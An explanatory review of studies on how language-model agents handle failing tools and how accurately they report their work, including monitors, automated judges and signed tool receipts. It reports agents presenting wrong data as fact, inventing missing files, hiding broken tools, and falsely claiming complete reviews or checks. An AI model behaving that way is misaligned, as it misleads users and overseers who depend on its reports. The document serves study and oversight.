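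Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the stronger Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory, regardless of what the tool returned. With the explained refusal, they answered 39% of the unanswerable questions correctly and a larger share incorrectly. An instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task, worked better for them, raising the share of "unknown" answers from about 1% to 17%, compared with 3% for the explained refusal. Search-R1, a model trained to search with rewards only for correct answers, almost never answered "unknown". In 72% of its wrong answers after explained refusals, its reasoning included a finding the tool had never returned.

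If an agent does respond to refusals, a wrong refusal can stop it from giving a correct answer. A stricter predictor, in which a language model read every passage, caught 61% to 71% of unanswerable questions with Qwen3-8B but also refused on about a third of answerable ones. With the same predictor, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on answerable questions in one set fell from 54% to 45%.

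## What language-model agents notice when a tool fails

An agent will run a known-answer test or switch to a backup tool only if it suspects something is wrong. Researchers who broke tools on purpose found that agents noticed most failures that came with an error message and missed many that didn't. Most of the models they tested are weaker than the best current ones, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

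### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so (2 + 3) × 5 could come back as 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with their best results without a calculator.

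The researchers then added a short disclaimer to the prompt, warning that the tool can sometimes be wrong and asking the model to verify the output. Among models that reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised accuracy from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 84% for Command-R+. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 started at 86% and 93% and gained only two or three points.

Warnings can also make a model too suspicious. In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject each output, and half the outputs were correct. After a warning, GPT-3.5 and Command-R rejected many of the correct ones. The larger models did better and caught most errors, even in problems they could not solve themselves. Their suspicion depended more on how much the wrong answer's text differed from the correct answer's than on the size of the numerical error.

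Sun and colleagues also tested more natural errors, from two tools in the software of a simulated household robot. One named the objects in view and the other chose the robot's next action. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to reject any output that would spoil the task, such as calling a tomato an apple when the robot needed the tomato. Their best F1 scores, which combine missed errors and false alarms, were between 60 and 69 out of 100. The disclaimer changed the score by two points or less in seven of eight comparisons. These models were better at redoing a calculation than at judging a scene, and a warning probably helps only if the model has a good way to check the output.

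### Error messages and wrong values

Agents usually encounter a faulty result in the middle of a longer task, when they are not looking for one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 24 tasks in simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar services. The six models were ordinary and reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. A separate model read what the agent said next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

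| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout error | 379 | 91.6% |
| An error for a missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| An error for a renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents noticed the three errors equally often, at 91.3% overall, although the errors call for different responses (trying again, finding another tool or rewriting the call). They noticed wrong values 32 percentage points less often. These were numbers off by 20% to 60%, lists with an item missing, or altered fields.

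Agents also reported a problem with 26.8% of correct results, so they would have complained about some of the wrong values even without noticing the errors. If they complain at that rate regardless of content, the corruption itself led them to complain about roughly 44% of the remaining wrong values.

An agent's complaint is weak evidence that a tool's result is wrong. If 10% of results are wrong, a complaint raises the probability that a particular result is wrong to 20%, and the absence of a complaint lowers it to 6%.

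Sethi and colleagues found the same split between signalled and unsignalled failures. In *AgentCheck* (2026), they gave five agents identical faulty replies, and all five did worst when the data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. DeepSeek handled 29 of 40 such cases, and Llama handled 13. In one case, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three agents presented that figure as current, and the other two read the year and found a newer one.

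An agent can also miss a mismatch when the tool itself works correctly. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first call after the agent had written it, for example from London to Manchester. The agent could catch this only by noticing that the reply did not fit its question. Across seven older models, the change raised the rate of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The starting rate was high partly because the prompt omitted the tools' parameter names, so many calls failed.

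### What an agent's words reveal

Kraishan's measure depends on what the agent wrote. An agent that spotted a wrong value but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. So does an agent that realised its mistake several steps later, because the judge saw only the agent's next statement.

The judge also made mistakes. Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand, and the judge agreed on 85.9% of the 92 that both had labelled. Corrected for chance, that is a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kraishan had first tried to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that noticed something odd and explained it away. Agreement on that scheme was only 0.47, so the study cannot show how often agents dismiss a correct suspicion.

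Among faults of the same type, agents recovered more often from those they noticed, though part of that advantage came from differences between models. The advantage doesn't appear in the overall totals, where agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. These totals mix faults that are easy to notice but hard to work around, such as a missing tool, with faults that are hard to notice but easy to work around, such as a single wrong value.

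Kraishan counted a recovery when the simulated service ended in the same state as in a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, and runs with a wrong value matched fault-free runs 60.4% of the time. The small difference does not show that wrong values are harmless, because the measure cannot detect errors that leave the service's state unchanged, such as when an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user.

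### Wrong answers from partial data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, compares agents' final answers with the truth. They built RetryRealistic, a test system with a real file system, real databases, a local web server and a command line. Four agents attempted 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, producing 2,100 faulted runs. DeepSeek-V4 ended 5.5% of its runs with a fabrication, Llama 3.1 70B 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 19.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 25.9%.

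"Fabrication" here means any wrong or unsupported answer that the agent states as fact, not only an invented value. In one run, a database query returned only half the rows, and the agent added them correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000. The true total was $48,750. A fabrication can therefore be an honest mistake by an agent that didn't notice the missing rows.

Agents fabricated most often when they received partial data, in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission and 6.1% when a database was locked. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. The true risk is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, the tool's output contained nothing for it to damage.

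These faults affected different tools and tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a second experiment that changed only the payload. They used 27 tasks and damaged the same call each time, with 324 runs for each payload.

| Payload | Correct answer | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
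| A denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated half as often after a denial as they did with partial data. They admitted failure about as often in both cases, but after a denial they more often found the right answer by another route. Every task had such a route, and an agent that believes it already has the data has no reason to look for one. Where no other route exists, a clear denial might lead to more admissions of failure, but this experiment could not test that.

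The gap between an empty result and a denial was only 3.8 points, which could be chance. The models differed widely. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a denial.

### Why agents that retry mostly end honestly

Kaynar and colleagues found that, on faults that never cleared, agents fabricated less often when they retried more. Agents that retried a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and ended in honest failure in 82.2%, while those that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7%.

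Retrying probably doesn't make an agent honest. The retry count includes only calls that visibly failed, so an agent that retried had already seen an error. The group with few retries also includes runs with partial data, where the call appeared to succeed and the agent had no reason to try again. When the error was a denied permission or a missing login, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried, so the type of fault explains much of the difference between the groups.

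"Honest failure" is also a generous label, because it includes runs that gave no answer. Each agent was limited to 20 steps, so some that kept retrying may have just reached the limit.

When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Repeating the call would have returned data with the same damage.

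### Recovery with and without an error message

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ToolMaze, a benchmark whose tasks often have more than one route to the goal. Failures could be signalled or unsignalled, and temporary or permanent. An agent counted as recovering if it successfully retried, took another route, or stopped when no route existed. The table shows average recovery rates with a prompt that warned agents about failures.

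| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled | 81% | 38% |
| Unsignalled | 28% | 18% |

The temporary column better shows whether agents notice a failure. The agent could fix either kind of temporary failure by calling the tool again, so the 54-point gap cannot come from one kind being harder to fix. Agents mostly failed to see the problem or to act on it. Permanent failures are hard to work around even with an error message, which leaves less room for a gap.

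Zhu and colleagues also meant these unsignalled failures to be obvious. They had a language model write false outputs detectable by common sense alone, such as a price of −$50 or a count of 10 beside an empty list. A query result with half its rows missing contains no such obvious error.

Larger models were only slightly better at recovering. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery. This is weak evidence for a trend because there are only six models, and they come from different developers and differ in more than size.

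Stronger models may already handle errors well when a tool reports them. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors into tasks on a private copy of GitLab, a service for managing code. Claude and OpenAI's Sol already completed the cases where recovery was possible, while GPT-4o mini needed more guidance. These results are weak evidence of how models handle wrong values that arrive without an error.

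### Telling agents to be careful

Kraishan added a line to the two Claude models' prompt asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it. The test covered only one instruction and one model family, but many developers would try this remedy first.

ToolMaze used a more specific warning, instructing agents to look for missing fields and unreasonable values, and to stop and report the problem if no tool could complete a step. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery from temporary unsignalled failures rose from 8% to 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 5% to 30%. Two weaker models, Qwen3.5-35B and MiniMax-M2.7, hardly changed. The stronger models could apparently recognise an absurd value when prompted to look for one. The wrong values in Kraishan's study often looked ordinary, so a careful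 reader could have missed them too.

Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission. It rose from 38% to 40% when agents received partial data, probably because they did not know that anything was missing. Sethi and colleagues had more success with a sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had worked.

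Software can also flag suspicious results for the agent. In *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), a program learned rules from fault-free runs, such as that a certain price is always positive. When a result broke a rule, the program attached a note naming the rule and listing other tools the agent could try. On difficult ToolMaze tasks where tools failed without any signal, this raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

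The measurable gain came from the note's list of tools. With only the warning, agents did no better than with no note at all, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. The samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the warning alone. An agent that knows a result is wrong may also need help finding an alternative.

The program can flag only what its rules cover. In a check on ToolMaze's harder tasks, it caught about 80% of unsignalled failures. It caught about 46% of failures made to imitate those from real systems, and only 6 of the 27 hidden inside plausible text.

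### A monitor that checks the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues also gave each agent a monitor, the stronger model Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined with ordinary code. Once an error had appeared, the model reviewed each step and could tell the agent to change course. Before the agent submitted its answer, the monitor made up to four checks:

1. Code looked for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objected if none of them appeared there.
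2. If the answer contained no value to check, the monitor asked the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculated the figure from the rows the agent had retrieved.
4. The model checked whether the agent had answered a different question from the one asked.

After an objection, the agent could revise its answer once and resubmit it. This limited the damage from false alarms, since an objection alone did not block an answer. An early version of the check only asked a model whether each answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

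The full monitor raised the rate of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped the two Llama models most. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls to each run, in which the agent itself took about 11 steps.

Against partial data, it reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The step-by-step review began only after an error, and partial data doesn't cause one, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 runs. The final checks used the same incomplete data as the agent. In the revenue example, recalculating the total from those rows gives $32,000 again, so the wrong answer passes. Jeffries's verifiers failed for the same reason.

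A monitor could catch the missing half with an independent count of the rows in the database.

### Whether reasoning helps agents notice

Two of these studies changed different things and measured different outcomes, so their findings on reasoning may not conflict, though they seem to. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication by 8.3 points. In a third comparison, Panthi and Abdelfattah switched extended reasoning on and off in the same models.

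| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Reasoning version or ordinary version | Whether the agent's next words treated the result as a problem | 9.3 points lower with reasoning |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Reasoning before each action allowed or removed | Whether the final answer was fabricated | 17.3% with reasoning, 25.6% without |
| Panthi and Abdelfattah | Extended reasoning on or off | Whether the agent completed the task | 27 of 160 with reasoning, 27 of 160 without |

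The sibling models Kraishan compares can differ in more than how long they reason. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had training that DeepSeek-V3 did not. The difference between siblings was 4.0 points for DeepSeek, 6.2 for Claude and 16.6 for Qwen, and only the Qwen result was clear in every analysis.

The measure may also undercount how often reasoning models notice errors. If a model works out privately that a result is wrong and then tries something else without saying why, the judge may record that it noticed nothing. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often than their siblings, which is consistent with silent noticing but also with a general tendency to try new things. Recovery rates did not clearly differ.

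Kaynar and colleagues kept the model the same, which makes it easier to attribute the change to reasoning. Correct answers stayed at about 45%, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures, which fell from 37% to 29%. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%. The researchers conclude that reasoning gives the agent a chance to spot bad data before using it. That is plausible, but they did not measure noticing separately. An agent without written reasoning might also notice the problem but be worse at reporting it honestly.

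The two results can therefore both be true. Writing out its reasoning may help an agent avoid a false answer, while a model trained to reason at length may comment on fewer faults than a similar model without that training. Kraishan's result doesn't show that switching off reasoning would help an agent notice more faults, and the result from Kaynar and colleagues doesn't show that a reasoning model is safer than an ordinary one.

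The third comparison suggests that extra reasoning alone does little to improve task completion after an unsignalled failure. Completion is a poor measure of honesty, though, because an agent that reports the failure gets the same score as one that invents a result.

Training models to reason may also make them more prone to tool hallucination, such as calling a tool that does not exist. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found this effect even when models were trained on mathematics problems without tools. Tool hallucination is a different mistake from trusting a bad result, but the finding is another reason not to assume that a reasoning model handles tools more carefully.

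A better way to test whether agents notice a wrong value would be to run the same model with reasoning on and off and observe what it does with the value. An agent that looks the value up again elsewhere has probably noticed something wrong, even if it never says so.

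## Agents that say they checked when they did not

A developer who delegates work to an agent often reads only its final message. Suppose the agent writes, "I scanned this release and found no known vulnerabilities." The developer has to trust that the scan happened, worked, and covered the whole release, and that the agent didn't scan an older version by mistake.

| What happened | Example | Where the evidence is |
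|---|---|---|
| The agent never ran the check | It wrote the message without calling the scanner | The log contains no scanner call |
| The check failed | The scanner stopped with an error | The exit code or error message |
| The check covered less than the agent claimed | The scanner read 40 of 60 packages | The list of packages it read, compared with the project's own list |
| The agent checked the wrong thing | It scanned last month's version | The folder and version in the command |

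In all four cases, the agent's message is an overclaim if the agent's own records contradict or don't support it. An agent that accurately reports an empty list from a silently broken scanner has not overclaimed.

### Pleasing the user or overstating the work

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. If the user writes, "I'm sure this release is fine, just confirm it," an agent may falsely report a clean scan to agree with them. If it makes the same report after a neutral request, the user's opinion can't be the reason.

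An experiment can separate sycophancy from other overclaiming by giving an agent the same task and tool results several times and changing only what the user expects. If the agent makes more false claims when the user hopes for good news, that is evidence of sycophancy. False claims it makes after a neutral request are overclaims made without pressure from the user.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that agents made many false claims even though the prompts expressed no opinion. Sycophancy, in the narrow sense of echoing a user's opinion, therefore doesn't explain these claims. A neutral prompt still puts some pressure on the agent, though, because anyone who asks for a review presumably wants a complete one.

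Developers also test sycophancy and false claims about completed work separately, and a good score on one test is not evidence of a good score on the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, scores sycophancy on conversations that resemble real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. The report classes false claims about completed work as "deception", which OpenAI tested on tasks with missing tools or information.

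Neither kind of evidence shows that an agent meant to mislead anyone, since it may have lost track of what it did. Stronger evidence would be reasoning in which the agent noted a failure just before it claimed success. Researchers could also ask the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, which files it had opened. If it answers correctly, it had the information and left it out.

### Checks that never ran

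Gurram counted how often 13 older models reported a tool's results without running any tool. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

The software around the models caused most of this. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer based on a predicted result in the same turn, then accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call. This happened in 462 of the proprietary models' 469 runs with no executed tool call.

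One model, Qwen2.5-14B, made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. Gurram's rates therefore don't show how often agents in general invent checks. A developer can prevent this failure by stopping the model's output as soon as it has written a tool call.

### Failures that agents left out

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed. The term "upward deception" comes from research on organisations, where it means that subordinates hide bad news from their superiors. The researchers count a case as upward deception if the agent's final report makes the task look more successful than its actions were, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

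| Situation | What counted as deception | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tools were broken | Answering without reporting this | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answering without reporting this | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| The agent had no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 72.5% |
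| The file to download did not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0% |

Some agents invented the missing file, saved it under the requested name and then analysed it. On average, this happened in 22% of tasks without a download tool and 45% of tasks where the file did not exist. The researchers counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the file it invented was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but nearly always labelled them as synthetic.

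Unlike the agents that unknowingly added up half a table, many of these agents saw evidence of a problem and did not report it. The broken tools returned error messages, and one log contains the line "Dose found: None" shortly before the agent gave a specific dose of a blood thinner.

The required answer format explains part of what the researchers call deception. Many tasks required the agent to choose one option from a list or return only a data structure, so it had nowhere to mention a broken tool. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models that had often concealed failures, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

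The researchers also tried telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem promptly. The agents then hid far fewer failures, though they still hid some. The deception rate fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5.

### What developers' own tests found

OpenAI had already found that its reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it had not. When testing GPT-5, the company disabled tools such as web browsing or made them return error codes, and measured how often the model gave a deceptive answer. It also set coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, and asked questions about charts after deleting the images.

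| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Missing chart image | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar situations, rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete a task, so the results show large gains on familiar kinds of problem. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 still failed to report broken file-reading tools in 62.5% of tasks. Those tasks used different tools and often imposed an answer format, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a model can learn to admit one kind of tool failure without learning to admit them all.

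Later system cards cover false claims about finished work more broadly. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and the card for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents to which it assigns part of its work) without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic.

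OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". It advises considering the results together with evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. An agent might report a broken tool honestly in an obvious test but not in ordinary work.

### Reviews with unread files

Smyth and colleagues left all the tools working. In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, agents review a set of files in each of five scenarios: planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Each scenario's files fit in every model's context window, so an agent could read them all.

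The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their own command-line programs and four open models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They measured what each agent had read from the transcript of its run:

1. For each file, they listed the lines that appear in no other file in the scenario.
2. They searched the output of the agent's tools for those lines, including anything its subagents had read.
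3. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared. A file name or path was not enough.
4. They gave a language model the list of untouched files along with the agent's final message and saved report. This judge decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review.

Ordinary code had already measured what the agent had read, so the judge only had to interpret the agent's words.

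In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It admitted this in fewer than one in five of those runs.

| Model | Runs with untouched files | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
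| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues combine the last two columns and call 80.4% of these incomplete reviews misleading. Failing to mention a gap is less serious than making a false claim, but the prompts had asked the agents to explain how they scoped their review, so an agent that did not mention one left part of the request unanswered. Separating the two changes how the models compare, because Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually did not mention the files it had skipped.

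The coverage rule is lenient, since it counts a file as covered once an agent has read one line of it. Among runs that covered every file, 17.8% read less than half of the unique lines. Those agents could call their review thorough without being counted as misleading, so the benchmark probably misses some overclaims.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. The difference was presumably due to unread material, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not.

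Agents that admitted they had not checked everything missed even more of the defects (76.8%), but the user knew that someone still had to check the other files.

A false claim to have checked can lead the user to underestimate the chance of a defect. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of containing one defect of this kind, and the agent reports finding none. By the formula for empty results, that chance falls to about 12% if the agent touched every file, but only to about 20% if it falsely claimed to have done so. The user may receive the same message in both cases, and then can't tell which figure applies.

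In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Agents required to use them were more likely to touch every file, but delegation did not make their reports more honest. Among delegating runs that left the review incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model. A main agent that receives only its subagents' summaries may lack information about which files they skipped.

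The three GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI had begun rewarding models for admitting failure, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. OpenAI said this training used tasks that were partly or entirely impossible. The OverclaimBench tasks were possible but tedious, and the agents stopped early though nothing forced them to.

The 67.9% figure applies to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. The benchmark has only five scenarios, and the researchers developed them mostly by testing Claude Opus. They used large sets of files with the evidence spread across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour.

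### False claims in real work reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from ordinary use with the records of the work that preceded them. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public projects. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

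An unfaithful claim is one that the records contradict or don't support. That includes wrong technical explanations as well as false statements about checks, so the share of reports with a false "I checked" is lower than the share with any unfaithful claim. The logs came from developers who had agreed to publish them, and results may differ for company projects.

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem.

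| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done", but had sent its changes to a branch that the developer's merge request did not use |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder contained 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without testing it separately |
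| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. They also over-represent errors that users can notice. A developer will soon discover that a feature doesn't work, but may never learn that the agent skipped a file.

One agent ran the linter Biome, which checks code for errors and bad style, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean."

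The line shows that Biome ran and changed nothing, but Biome can print the same summary after listing errors. A later run found a formatting error. The agent had discarded the output that would have supported or contradicted its claim, as a badly written wrapper does.

Another agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a mock client as a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. The agent had run a real test, but not under the conditions the user cared about.

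Only 3.8% of the 339 false claims were about actions the agent had not taken or had taken differently. Most accompanied real edits, tests or uploads. A reviewer who confirms only that a test ran will miss most of them. The reviewer also has to check what the test covered and which version it used.

Correcting the problems took a median of three more messages from the user and almost six minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

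### Why automated judges miss false success

A company could ask a second model to read each run and decide whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on customer-service agents that changed bookings and handled refunds in simulated databases. The final state of the database showed whether the agent had completed the task. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed success in its closing message.

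Advani tested five models as judges, with several prompts, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.64.

Most of the judges had read the whole run, including the tool results, but they seem to have relied on the confident tone of the agent's closing message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 with the full run and 0.64 after Advani removed that message. The judges also rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than runs in which it made a false claim, although the agent had failed in both. A judge that reads only the closing message would have only the tone and content of the claim as evidence.

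Advani did better with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on the words in true and false success messages, which scored 0.83 on new tasks. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the runs reviewed would be false alarms.

The classifier learns how agents talk in a particular setting, not whether their claims are true. Its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It can help staff decide which runs to read first, but it could fail if the agents' phrasing changes.

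Yang and colleagues had much better results with a judge that checks one claim at a time. Their FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any of Advani's judges. It splits a report into claims and compares each one with the record of the work, guided by the categories from their study. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

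| | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 93.06% |
| Plain request | 59.7% | 78.8% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The plain request scored fairly well on this measure because most claims were faithful and easy to accept, but it missed two in five of the unfaithful claims.

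The experiment can't show how much the categories themselves helped, because FaithDetector also had to judge every claim separately and cite evidence. The same researchers wrote the categories, checked the answers and built the detector, so the detector may repeat their mistakes. Advani's judges also had a different question to answer, whether the whole task had succeeded, which can depend on a missing step anywhere in the run.

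FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim, since the command normally creates that file.

A judge of this kind is also limited by the records it reads, as Jeffries's verifiers were when the tool output was misleading.

### Receipts for tool calls

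The surrounding software can keep a record that the agent cannot alter. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that produces a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output, which are short codes computed from the data that change if the data changes. The software signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one.

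NabaOS then compares the agent's claims with the receipts. If the agent refers to a call that has no receipt, it invented the call. If it reports five emails and the receipt shows three, the count is wrong.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 written examples, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91.3% of cases in which the agent reported no results although the tool had returned some. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean examples. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their rates average 87%. Errors in real reports may also be subtler than planted ones.

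When an agent claims that nothing was there, NabaOS checks only that the tool returned zero results. It would therefore mark the claim as supported even if the empty list came from a broken scanner. Basu states that the system does not protect against tools that return wrong data. A receipt could expose this problem only if it recorded how many packages the scanner read.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) adds detail about failures to receipts. The system sits between the agent and its tools and records whether a call finished normally, returned an error, was invalid and never ran, or crashed partway. Only a call that finished normally can support a claim of success. The system also compares any file, web address or other target named in the agent's message with the target of the call, which can catch some cases where the agent checked the wrong object.

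In a live test with 60 agent messages, the system caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 supported ones. At those rates, if one message in ten contained an unsupported claim, only about 22% of the system's alarms would be correct, and users would probably start ignoring them. The system also monitors only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with direct access to a command line could act without leaving a receipt.

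A receipt should record the command that ran, which may differ from the one the agent wrote. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 command-line calls from real sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code's command-line tool had altered 12% of the calls that contained code, special characters or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any error in 80.7% of cases. An agent could therefore get results for a different search pattern from the one it wrote, and unknowingly misreport what it had searched for.

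People can easily blame the wrong component for such errors. When the researchers judged failures from the agents' transcripts, they attributed 95.1% to the language model, but the software between the model and the command line had caused more than half of them.

### Running the check again

Repeating a check gives the reviewer evidence that does not depend on the agent's account. For a test suite, the reviewer can simply run the tests on the exact version the agent delivered. The reviewer should write the command from the original request instead of copying the agent's. A copied command would use the same wrong folder or the same filter, and in the linter case it would print "Checked 236 files" again.

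Having someone else check during the task may also help. In Advani's data, false success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user could inspect the result independently. Telecom is a single setting with 15 cases of false success, and it also differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison only suggests an effect.

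A repeated check can also be faulty. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, re-examined ten software fixes an agent on their own platform had announced as complete. They searched each file the agent had named for the code the fix should have added, and did not confirm four of the fixes. They conclude that nobody should accept such announcements without an independent check.

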